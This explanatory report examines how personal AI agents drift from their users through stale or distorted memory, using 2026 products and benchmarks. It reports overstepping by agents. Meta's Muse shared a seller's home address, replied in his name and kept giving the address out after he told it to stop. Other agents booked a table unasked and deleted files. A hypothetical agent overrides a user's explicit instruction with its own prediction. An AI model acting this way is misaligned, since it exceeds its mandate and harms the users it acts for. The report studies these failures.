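# How Personal AI Agents Drift from the People They Act For

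## What a personal agent is, and what it means for one to drift from its user

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person, such as booking, buying or replying, with some freedom to decide how. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a prompt, an agent runs the same kind of large language model in a loop, so it can keep acting while its user is asleep or in a meeting. Over months of use, it builds a picture of the user from past conversations, choices and files, and relies on that picture when the user has not specified what to do. But people change, and sometimes they ask for things nobody would have predicted from their past. Drift is a growing gap between what the agent acts on and what the user now wants or has asked for.

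### Personal agents in late 2026

Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States on September 22, 2026, and people downloaded it 3 million times within a week, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026). Muse sends email, books travel, fills in forms and negotiates. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the agent as working on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in the cloud that serves one user and holds that user's data and logins. It keeps working after the user closes the app. It acts on details the user mentioned only once, and can recall friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. The user can tell it to forget specific things.

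Users choose which apps Muse can access and what it can do in each, such as whether it can only read their email or also send it. A second program, the Sentinel, allows each action, blocks it or asks the user to approve it. Meta's executives acknowledged in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that people who must approve every small step start approving by reflex. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions but not about lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized. That seems a sensible tradeoff, but a wrong picture of the user can go uncorrected longest in small, repeated actions because nobody checks them.

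OpenAI followed a week later with dots, which its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer. According to the Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), they connect to more than 4,000 apps and learn the user's preferences and way of thinking as the two work together. On December 2, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday uses such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill, or noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and starting a refund request once the user approves.

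OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory. That memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, so a dot's information about its user can be much older than the dot itself. Users can switch off memory sharing between ChatGPT and a dot, but *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that this does not automatically delete what the dot has already received.

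Other agents run on equipment the user owns or rents. OpenClaw, an open-source project by the developer Peter Steinberger, runs on a home computer or a cheap rented server and connects to messaging apps, calendar, email and files. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes a consultant in Bengaluru who uses OpenClaw to scan the barcodes on his groceries and remind him what is about to expire. These agents usually keep a text file, often named soul.md, that describes their character and values and lists what they must not do without asking. MK also includes Google's Gemini Spark among the agents that now run errands, read email and shop for people.

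### What the user wants, has said, and seems likely to want

An agent's principal is the person it acts for. For a personal agent, this is normally the user. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper on always-present assistants, adds the idea of a mandate, which is an authorization that sets what the agent may do on the principal's behalf and that the principal can revoke. An instruction is something the principal has told the agent to do or not do, either once ("book the 9:15") or as a standing rule ("nothing before nine").

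The user model is everything the agent has stored or inferred about the user and uses to make decisions, whether as notes, a profile or learned parameters. The memory system, the software that decides what to record and what to retrieve later, strongly affects what the model contains. The model includes both what the user stated outright and what the system guessed. Caswell, in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, points out that a user can spot and delete a wrong fact in seconds, while a wrong assumption shapes every later answer and is the hardest thing to see.

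What the user wants, what the user has said and what the agent's model predicts can all differ. The agent never observes what the user wants. Ferreira treats this as a general feature of assistants, whose picture of the principal's condition is always an estimate that must stay open to correction. The agent has to rely on the user's words and its own prediction, and both are imperfect guides. People give instructions in a hurry, leave out exceptions and forget to withdraw old instructions.

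Choosing between a prediction and an instruction by which has the better record has two problems. Predictions are based on the past, so a good record on ordinary days is weak evidence that the agent will predict correctly when the user asks for something new. An instruction is also more than evidence of what the user would enjoy, because it carries the user's authority over their own lunch, money or inbox, which even an accurate prediction lacks.

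### Dana's lunch

Dana has an agent that orders her weekday lunch. Each morning for three months, it shows her a few dishes, and all sixty times she picks one with meat. The agent then begins to order without asking, and soon afterwards Dana stops eating meat.

Suppose the agent's user model only counts lunches and weights them equally. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to turn counts into a forecast, adds one to each tally and divides by the new total. After sixty meat lunches and no others, the rule gives a 61/62, or 98%, chance that Dana wants meat tomorrow. What happens next depends on what information the agent receives and how it uses it.

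In one version, Dana tells nobody and changes nothing in the app, and the agent orders chicken. This is a mistake of ignorance, because the agent had no evidence that a different order would be better. It could have asked, and designers have to decide how often an agent should ask when nothing seems wrong.

In another version Dana still gives no instruction, but five days running she swaps the agent's order for a vegetarian dish. The counting model now puts the chance that she will choose meat at 61/67, or 91%, and on the sixth day the agent orders meat again. If Dana's tastes had not changed, and each day carried an independent 1-in-62 chance of a vegetarian choice, the probability of five in a row would have been about one in 900 million. The evidence of a change was overwhelming, but the model hardly registered it because it weighs an order from the first week as heavily as yesterday's.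 This is staleness, the form of drift in which the user has changed and the user model has not. The ignorant agent also fits that definition, but the word is more useful for cases where evidence arrived and the agent failed to learn from it, since a better model would fix those. OpenAI's *Dreaming* uses the same word for a problem in the company's own product, presenting a new memory system as a response to "staleness, correctness, and scalability challenges" across hundreds of millions of users and several years of use.

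Finally, suppose Dana writes "vegetarian from now on". The agent stores the message and still has it the next morning, but orders the beef because its model still predicts that she prefers beef. This is substitution, the form of drift in which the agent follows its user model even though the user has said or chosen otherwise. A better prediction might lead to the right lunch, but it wouldn't fix the underlying fault, which is that the agent lets predictions outweigh instructions.

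| | What Dana wants | What Dana has said | What has reached the agent | What the model predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | Vegetarian | Nothing | Sixty meat lunches | Meat |
| Staleness | Vegetarian | Nothing | Sixty meat lunches, then five swaps | Meat |
| Substitution | Vegetarian | "Vegetarian from now on" | Sixty meat lunches and the message | Meat |

Dana gets the same lunch in every row, so she cannot tell from the delivery which fault caused it. The faults are even harder to tell apart if the memory system stores her message but never retrieves it. That failure is staleness, because the agent made its decision without the instruction and did not override it. But it looks like substitution, because the agent orders meat after she told it not to. To separate the two, someone would need a record of what information the agent had when it placed the order, not just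 a list of its actions.

An agent can also doubt an instruction without substituting its own view. When its own estimate favours something other than what the user asked for, deference means following the instruction or asking first. If Dana usually orders the steak on Fridays, an agent defers to her by asking whether her instruction covers Fridays too, rather than quietly ordering the steak.

### Failures of other kinds

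Many of the accidents that users of personal agents reported in 2026 were not drift. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, recounts that the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant named Instinct to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. Axios notes that an OpenClaw agent deleted files from the Mac of Summer Yue, who works at Meta. As a rough test, an accident is not drift if it could have happened on the first day of use. Yeh's booking could have, because the assistant only had to misread his request.

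A provider's conflict of interest is a separate problem. If Dana's agent chose the more expensive of two vegetarian restaurants because its maker earned more there, it might understand Dana perfectly and the order would still not serve her. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), citing the newsletter Platformer. The plan does not show that commissions influence anything Muse does. Meta also states that Muse does not share conversations with its advertising systems, though that promise covers data, not commissions. The law of agency has long had rules for agents with interests of their own.

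Agents can also be attacked. In September the security researcher Patrick Wardle exposed a flaw in Muse's Mac app that could have let malware already on a computer hijack the assistant. Vogel writes that Meta quickly patched it. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz warns that outsiders could take advantage of agents, or that agents could go beyond what their users told them to do. The second danger includes drift in the form of substitution, but it also includes Yeh's dinner booking.

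The best-known Muse incident shows how much harm an agent can do with almost no history with its user. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse handle the sale. On a Saturday, four days after Muse's release, a buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available. Muse agreed on a price and sent him Robb's home address. Usman arrived that evening with his wife and daughter and texted that he was there. Muse answered from Robb's account, "yep I'm here!" Robb was not there and knew nothing about the exchange. Usman gave up after 20 minutes. An hour later Muse apologized to him, again in Robb's name, for having "got tied up".

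How this happened is partly disputed. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location. When he asked Muse to handle his Marketplace messages, it offered him "Allow One Time" or "Allow Always". He picked the second, expecting that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer, but according to Bot Mutiny, the choice let Muse answer every future message with whatever information he had supplied. David Singleton of Meta wrote that in similar reports the company had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and asking for permission correctly. Muse told Robb that it had wrongly combined the pickup location with the approval of automatic replies, and added, "I never asked for consent." That explanation fits the other facts, but a language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of its cause.

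Whichever account is right, Muse's information about Robb was correct and only two days old. He had not changed, and no long record of his habits outweighed what he said. Muse's error was to treat its mandate as wider than Robb had understood it to be.

What happened afterwards is harder to classify. Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it, and he says it gave the address to five of them. Muse did the opposite of what it was told, as it might in a case of substitution, but nothing in the reports suggests that it predicted Robb would want his address shared. The earlier "Allow Always" may still have been in effect, or the new instruction may never have reached the step that writes replies.

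### A problem without a settled name

Researchers have no agreed term for this whole problem and study its parts separately. In machine learning, "concept drift" means any change over time in the relationship a model has learned, whether or not a person is involved. Research on sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, examines how systems respond to what they know of a user's opinions. Theorists of AI control ask when a machine should let a human overrule it. Under the legal rule of substituted judgment, a guardian should decide as the represented person would have decided. Ferreira studies a related question, when an assistant should act at all, and finds that inference about the user's state, the management of interruptions and the governance of mandates also have separate literatures. The terms differ too. Ferreira writes of behaviour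 that "drifts" when it leaves the bounds of its authorization, which would include Robb's case but not Dana's stale profile.

There is little direct evidence on long use. In early December 2026, Muse and dots had both been on the market for less than the three months over which Dana picked her sixty lunches. Most experiments on parts of the problem use simulated users and short runs.

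## How a memory system builds and distorts a picture of the user

A large language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Any information about the user has to be in the prompt, the text the model receives each time it runs, and a personal agent's memory system determines which parts of the past are included. It can supply the raw log of everything the user has said and done, search that log and supply only the passages that resemble the current request, or have a language model keep a short profile of the user and rewrite it as new material comes in. Products mix these designs. ChatGPT saves short notes and also runs a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that draws on many conversations at once. OpenClaw keeps text files that the agent reads and edits.

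Suppose Dana writes to her lunch agent, "My stomach's been off, so nothing too spicy for lunch this week." She gives a reason and limits the request to food that is too spicy, to lunch, and to one week. Three months later, the agent picks a restaurant for her birthday dinner and rules out the Sichuan place she loves. The agent can make this mistake without a major error at any single step.

### Deciding what to record

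Dana didn't ask the agent to remember anything, which is normal. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from the donated ChatGPT histories of 80 people and found that only 4% followed an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) similarly found that, among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, ChatGPT had saved over 95% of entries without being asked. Both studies identified requests by searching the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember this". This method would miss requests worded differently, though probably not enough of them to change the findings much. Both studies also looked at ChatGPT's saved notes, so their figures may not apply to dreaming.

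Even in conversations where ChatGPT saved something, only about one in eleven of the user's messages led to a saved memory. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should skip short-lived facts and, unless the user asks, sensitive ones such as health information. Dana's remark is both short-lived and sensitive. Yet 35% of the participants had health information in their saved memories.

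Not saving the remark could also cause a problem, since the agent might order Dana a vindaloo the next day. She needs the agent to remember the remark for a week.

### Turning a remark into a note

Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said. This suggests that most entries weren't invented, but a grounded entry can still distort. "Dana avoids spicy food" is grounded in her remark, but it leaves out the reason, the meal and the end date, and turns "nothing too spicy" into nothing spicy. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits, so her note might become "Dana has a stomach condition". About half of the entries in the smaller study contained psychological information. One recorded that a named user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions",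 which someone might say about themselves after one bad week.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracks this step more closely with the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark, a set of 1,600 tasks run with sixteen models on two agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent. In each task, a scripted user makes a claim during a five-message chat. The researchers then erase the conversation and open a new chat with three questions that the claim might bear on. The claim can carry over only if the agent wrote it down.

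In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, as a stable preference, a background fact or a procedure to follow in future. In 25.0%, it omitted the wording that showed the claim was only something the user had said. In one task, the user described bankruptcy as a strategic "reset button" for a savvy business owner. Hermes-Agent, running a small Qwen model, saved a single line labelled as a user note. OpenClaw, running a larger Qwen model, filed the idea under the user's "Business background" and "Philosophy", and its later answers got the worst possible score on all four of the benchmark's measures for individual answers.

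The way a user phrases something strongly affects whether the agent saves it. OpenClaw saved 7% of the claims that users presented as passing opinions and 77% of those they presented as procedures for future use. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of the opinions and 74% of the claims presented as notes the user had written. OpenClaw might well not save Dana's offhand remark, but it probably would save the same words under the heading "Lunch rules".

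### Merging notes

As notes pile up, a memory system combines them, and the result can include claims that appeared in none of the original notes. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that had read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance and another £25,000. It summarised these amounts as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, it answered "You will receive £20,000", a figure that no email supported. Similarly, Dana's stomach note and an old request for oat milk could merge into "Dana follows a gentle diet for digestive problems".

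Merging can also fail because new information never enters the memory. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark that scores the recording, updating and use of memories separately, found weaknesses at each stage. *MemReader* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark's updating test, the memory product Zep made 47% of the updates correctly and omitted 52%, while the best of the paper's new models made 95% correctly. Zep almost never wrote a false update, so its failures would be hard to notice from reading the notes, and they matter most after a change in the user's life.

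### Rewriting the profile again and again

A profile that a model keeps rewriting goes through the last two steps many times. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mild preference could grow stronger through repeated rewriting. A user says, "I like mild spicy food." One rewrite turns this into "likes spicy food" and a later one into "loves very spicy food", and the agent then suggests ghost pepper wings. Each version is a passable paraphrase of the one before, but a model that sees only the latest version cannot tell that the user originally said "mild".

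They call this semantic drift and define its size after *T* rewrites as

$$\delta(M_T, K_{\text{true}}) = 1 - \text{sim}\big(E(M_T), E(K_{\text{true}})\big)$$

Here *M* is the memory and *K* is an ideal record of the truth. An unedited log of what the user said can stand in for *K*. *E* converts text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A faithful memory therefore scores 0, and the score rises as the memory's meaning moves away from the record's.

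Lam and colleagues use the spicy food example only as an illustration. They did not measure drift in any working system, and they leave their predictions for others to test. The formula might also miss the change they describe, because "likes mild spicy food" and "loves very spicy food" share a topic and could have similar embeddings, even though they should lead to different dinners. It also doesn't capture staleness, because a perfect record of what Dana said in March scores 0 no matter what she wants now.

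The closest measurement comes from puzzle solving. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual reasoning puzzles that GPT-5.4 always solved without memory, and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. It still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of revision when it drew its lessons from the whole set at once, but its accuracy fell to 53% by the tenth round when it revised them after each puzzle. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the piecemeal rewriting caused the drop. One cause was that the model dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, much as a user profile might lose "for lunch" and "this week".

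More capable models had the problem too. When Zhang and colleagues let agents manage their own memory over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still higher than its score without memory. These results are good evidence that repeated rewriting can lose information. They are weak evidence about what happens to stored preferences, and they give no reason to expect rewriting to strengthen those preferences rather than weaken them.

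### Safeguards against a drifting profile

Lam and colleagues propose a design called Stability and Safety Governed Memory, or SSGM. Its main safeguard is an unedited log kept alongside the profile, which lets the system periodically correct the profile against what the user actually said. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total error after *T* rewrites is at most *T*ε. Correcting the profile every *N* rewrites limits the error to about *N*ε, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. With nightly rewrites and an ε of 0.01, the limit after 100 nights is 1.0 without corrections and about 0.07 with weekly ones, plus that leftover error. The proof assumes that the correction works, but a language model doing the correcting could repeat the errors it is meant to fix.

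SSGM also restricts who can read which memories, checks where the memories came from, and rejects any new note that contradicts a protected set of core facts. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the last check could block a real change, such as a new address, and they consider telling drift from a legitimate update still an open problem.

A further safeguard lets unused notes fade. The weight of a note is

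$$w = e^{-(t/\eta)^{\kappa}}$$

where *t* is the time since the system last retrieved it, and η and κ set the speed and shape of the decay. If η is 30 days and κ is 1, a note the agent used yesterday has a weight of 0.97 and one it hasn't used for 60 days has a weight of 0.14. The trouble is that frequent use doesn't make a note true. If Dana's agent consults "avoids spicy food" before every lunch, the note stays fresh forever, while a nut allergy that rarely comes up could fade away.

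### Finding the right note

Even an accurate note has no effect unless the system includes it in the prompt for the relevant task. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the three memory designs do this. Agents arranged food deliveries, in-store purchases and travel for 56 simulated users, who had more than 2,000 preferences between them. The agents had to work out these preferences from synthetic chats and shopping records, about a fifth of which were misleading or irrelevant. One instance of a language model played the user and another graded the results.

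In the full-history condition, the model received all the records. In the retrieval condition, the system split the records into passages of 512 tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word) and gave the model up to eight passages that most resembled the request. In the profile condition, the model rewrote a summary of at most 4,096 tokens whenever new records arrived. Its instructions were to keep valid preferences, update contradicted ones and add new ones. They did not require it to keep the date or the user's own words.

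One simulated user asked for a bowl of Cantonese sweet soup, and two shops sold a durian soup under the same name, one rated 5.0 and the other 4.0. She liked durian and preferred delivery from shops rated at least 4.3, but mentioned neither preference in her request. When the agent had her profile or full history, it chose the higher-rated shop. When it relied on retrieval, the search returned passages about durian but none about ratings, and the agent ordered from the 4.0 shop without checking. Over her 20 tasks, the agent earned an average of 0.18 more reward with the profile than with retrieval, mainly because the search missed relevant preferences that were in storage.

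She was an unusual case. The study tested 27 model configurations, some of which were the same model with extended reasoning on or off. The profile had the higher average score in 23 of them, but its lead averaged only about 0.02 across all 27. Retrieval was more dependable, succeeding in all four attempts at a task more often than the profile in 25 of the 27 configurations. One possible reason is that a search returns the same passages for the same request, whereas a model may summarise the same records differently each time.

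The scores for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the study, show the tradeoff:

| Design | What the model receives | What can go wrong | Average score | Success in all four attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | All past records | The model overlooks a relevant detail | 0.503 | 0.337 |
| Retrieval | Up to eight similar passages | The search misses a preference that the request doesn't resemble | 0.430 | 0.299 |
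| Rewritten profile | One short summary | A rewrite drops or changes a detail | 0.454 | 0.259 |

Some configurations did better with a profile than with the full history. Of the nine that scored above 0.4 with the full history, eight did worse with a profile, but 13 of the other 18 did better. A summary seems to help models that perform poorly with long records, and to leave out information that the better ones could have used. But an agent can't put an ever-growing history into every prompt, so it still has to select what to include, even with a stronger model.

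The traced case also contains something like the hardening that Lam and colleagues describe. In the benchmark's own list, the user "prefers" shops rated at least 4.3, but in the profile this became a "hard gate". The stronger wording may have come from her records rather than from the rewriting. It did no harm here because the grading rules also required a rating of at least 4.3, but a real person might have been happy with a closer shop rated 4.2.

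### What a note does in the prompt

A model can ignore a note even when it is in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues gave models the correct preferences directly, the DeepSeek models averaged 52.7% and the Claude models 51.2%, and most other families scored below 50%. Scores were lower still on tasks where the agent had to notice missing information. For example, one simulated user liked strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon, and asked for a coffee before a meeting without saying when it was, so the agent should have asked. Claude models averaged 27.4% on tasks like this, against 46.0% on the ordinary personalisation tasks.

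A model can also rely too heavily on a saved note. In the sycophancy benchmark, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Part of that gap could arise because agents save claims they would have relied on anyway, or because some tasks invite both saving and agreement. Mao and colleagues therefore also compared runs of the same task, where the gap was 28.4 percentage points, and runs with the same pairing of model and framework, where it was 25.3 points.

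The language model that graded the answers could see the agent's saved notes, and its instructions defined sycophancy partly as agreement with them. This may have inflated the difference. The agent also had good reason to question the claims, such as the idea that decluttering is never right. By contrast, if Dana's note about spicy food affects her lunch that week, the memory system is working as intended.

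The worry is that the agent will apply the lunch note to other areas of Dana's life. When the follow-up questions came from a different area of life, agents relied on the claim in 17.8% of runs without a saved note and 43.4% with one. Using the lunch note to plan the birthday dinner would be a small example of this. The note could also change the filters the agent sets in a restaurant search, where Dana is less likely to see its effect.

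Newer models failed much less often. On Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. Across the latest models from four families, the failure rate was 40.8% with a saved note and 16.8% without one. For their predecessors, it was 75.9% with a note and 47.3% without. Mao and colleagues emphasise that a saved note now multiplies the failure rate by 2.4, up from 1.6. But the gap shrank from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points, so the multiple rose mainly because the new models fail much less often without a note.

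Taking a claim back in conversation helped only a little. With MiniMax-M3 on Hermes-Agent, it lowered the failure rate on questions in the same area from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete the saved note lowered the rate to 30.3%, and telling it beforehand not to save the claim worked about as well.

### As memories accumulate

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested whether storing more ordinary memories makes an agent less safe even when nobody is attacking it. When they ran an agent on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations accumulated both with and without memory, partly because the later emails were more sensitive. Counting violations over time therefore can't show whether memory makes the agent less safe.

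So they held the test fixed and changed only the memory. They saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and gave the agent the same 40 requests with each copy, without letting the requests add to it. They also ran each request with no memory. They attributed a violation, such as leaking private information or making an unauthorised promise, to memory only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved.

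The experiments covered eight memory designs, using the Enron mailboxes and two synthetic offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions. For most designs, violations became more common as memory grew. In the synthetic offices, designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that favoured recent exchanges often stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling past interactions weakened the effect for some designs but did not remove it, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original wording. This fits the severance example, but the designs also differ in other ways, so summarising may not be the cause.

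The researchers chose requests that had already caused at least one design to fail in a pilot run, so these rates don't estimate everyday risk. A random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The measure also counts the harm that memory caused without subtracting the violations it prevented.

A separate experiment used OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw. The agents had saved notes on how to carry out routine software tasks, and following those notes could expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers then added as many as 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated developer conversations to memory. Exposures became more common in all seven combinations of model and platform. With GPT-5.4, they reached two of the 20 test tasks (10%) on OpenClaw and six (30%) on SecLaw. No agent flagged the problem. The researchers suggest that safety instructions have less effect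 as the prompt grows, and that routine talk of configurations makes handling credentials seem normal, either of which would explain the increase.

Most of these failures are not drift, since a leaked password has little to do with what the user wants. In one that comes much closer, an email thread contained a corrected postcode, but the agent answered with the old one from its memory. The researchers also built a monitor that uses what the agent has retrieved to predict a violation before the agent answers. It caught 97% of violations in the medical practice and 98% at the registrar's office, but its published scores imply that roughly half of its warnings in the medical practice, and a larger share at the registrar's office, were false alarms.

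## When the user changes and the stored picture does not

A memory system could accurately record everything Dana says and still end up wrong about her, because people change. How often this happens depends on how much people's preferences change during the months an agent acts for them.

### How much people change

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Each time, they also named an upcoming event that would be new to them, picked six preferences it could change, and rated those. Two weeks later, they said whether the event had happened and rated the six preferences again.

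The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, enough to go from mildly liking something to disliking it. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way, 17.5% met this test (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The share rises to 45.7% with a cutoff of two points and falls to 6.6% with a cutoff of four.

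Someone who had one such event every two weeks would have about two of these shifts in six months, so an agent that acts for a person over a year will probably be out of date at some point. But 17.5% is not a rate of everyday drift, because participants described experiences that were new to them and picked preferences the experience might affect, and both choices push the figure up. People also rarely give exactly the same ratings twice, even when nothing has happened. The calculation left out delayed and cancelled events, which could have shown how much ratings vary on their own. Two weeks is too short to tell whether a change lasted. Almost all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

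Ratings capture what people say about themselves. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, looked at what people do, using more than a million social media actions, such as likes, saves and skips, from 30-day periods. They traced how 200 users' interest in different kinds of content rose and fell, and sorted 1,554 sustained patterns into four groups:

| Pattern | Share | What the user does | What an agent should do |
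| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforced | 77% | Keeps coming back to the subject | Rely on the preference |
| Diminishing | 13% | Gradually loses interest | Give the old evidence less weight |
| Emerging | 8% | Develops a new interest | Notice it while the evidence is still thin |
| Bursty | 1% | Shows a short spike of interest | Treat it as temporary unless it returns |

About a fifth of the patterns were growing or fading within a month. But each "user" in the data is a blend of about ten people with similar interests, to protect privacy, so a shift in the blend may not match a shift in any one of them. The analysis covers only sustained patterns, which probably makes short spikes look rarer than they are.

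So most preferences hold steady over a month, and an agent that assumed constant change would often be wrong. But the preferences that do change still cause problems. *AtomRec* (2026), a study of AI recommendation systems, found that every method it tested did worse for users whose later choices differed more from their earlier ones.

### Remembering without updating

Li and colleagues used their human data to build a test of whether AI models keep up with such changes. Language models wrote conversations spanning six months for each of 360 simulated users, averaging about 163,000 tokens per user. Each life event had a 15% chance of changing some of the user's preferences. The user mentions the event, but the new preference is never stated in that conversation. Each of the test's 4,245 questions offers five possible replies to the user's latest message, and the model must pick the one that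 suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she likes replies full of imagery and stories. Over the autumn her restaurant has a fire and she wins a heritage award, and the simulation changes her preference to step-by-step plans. In December, nervous about a radio debate the next day, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The correct reply gives her three steps, while a reply based on her September preference tells a story about a lone advocate walking past shuttered shops.

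It may not be obvious why a fire and an award would make someone want numbered steps, so the researchers checked whether people could make such inferences. They showed three annotators a user's earlier preference and what the user had said about the event. A majority picked the intended new preference on 87% of 60 questions. The annotators had a much easier task than the models, because they read a short extract and knew which preference was at issue.

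The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, nine from Google and eight from Anthropic. The newest included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so all 25 are older than the leading models of late 2026. Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8% correct. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% that random guessing would give.

Those low scores are largely due to how the researchers chose the questions. To remove any that a model could answer from the five replies alone, they posed each candidate question to five models without the user's history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. Fewer than one in ten candidates passed. Suppose that models tend to choose warm, encouraging replies whoever the user is. The filter keeps a question only when that choice is wrong, so a model that ignores the history and chooses as usual will do worse than random guessing. When the researchers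 required only three of the five models to fail, the average score rose by 11.9 percentage points. A score of 52.8% therefore doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 would misjudge real users about half the time.

Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 points. All 25 also picked the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. The outdated reply made up 29.2% of their wrong answers on average, compared with an expected 25%.

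The second result is weaker than it sounds, because nearly all of the models' extra tendency to choose the outdated reply comes from questions written by one model, OpenAI's o3. The outdated reply made up 38.2% of errors on those questions, but only 25.7% on those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote more than half of the benchmark. The accuracy gap is more consistent, at between 2.5 and 2.9 points in all three sets, but it is small. The models also got most questions about unchanged preferences wrong, which means that much of the difficulty has nothing to do with change.

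Better evidence comes from a smaller experiment with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues cut each history down to the conversations that mattered, typically about 5,300 tokens. If the models had been losing the relevant facts in a long record, this should have helped. It did not:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
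| --- | --- | --- |
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Adding a sentence in which the user says that their preference changed after the event and names the new one raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well. This separates remembering what the user said from updating the picture of what they want. Both models had access to the user's statements in every case, but without the extra sentence they had to work out for themselves that someone who has just become a chief executive may no longer want long philosophical discussions.

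Even then, GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong reply about half the time. It correctly labelled the preference expressed in 82% of individual replies, so some of its errors must come from failing to apply a preference it had been given. VitaBench 2.0 also found this weakness.

The usual memory designs don't solve the problem. A conversation about a promotion shares few words with a later request for advice, so a search based on the request tends to miss it. One standard search method found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for picking at random. Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% with the full history to between 40% and 43% with any of the four search methods. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also did worse with notes than with the conversations themselves. They wrote the notes from the relevant conversations, with an instruction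 to record any preference that had changed and why, and scored 21.5% and 42.0% when answering from those notes.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with simpler facts. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, with three questions about each. One asks whether the user still cycles to work. Another wrongly assumes so, for instance by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third just asks for a commuting plan. The best model answered 55.2% of all questions correctly. Models often retrieved the newer remark but failed to act on it.

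The broken leg also shows why deleting the old note can be a mistake. The user will probably want to cycle again in a few months, so the agent needs to suspend the preference and keep it on file.

### Weighing old lunches against new ones

Dana gives her agent even less information, since she never mentions a life event and only swaps the lunch it orders for a vegetarian dish five days in a row. The agent has to decide how much those five choices should count against the sixty meat lunches before them.

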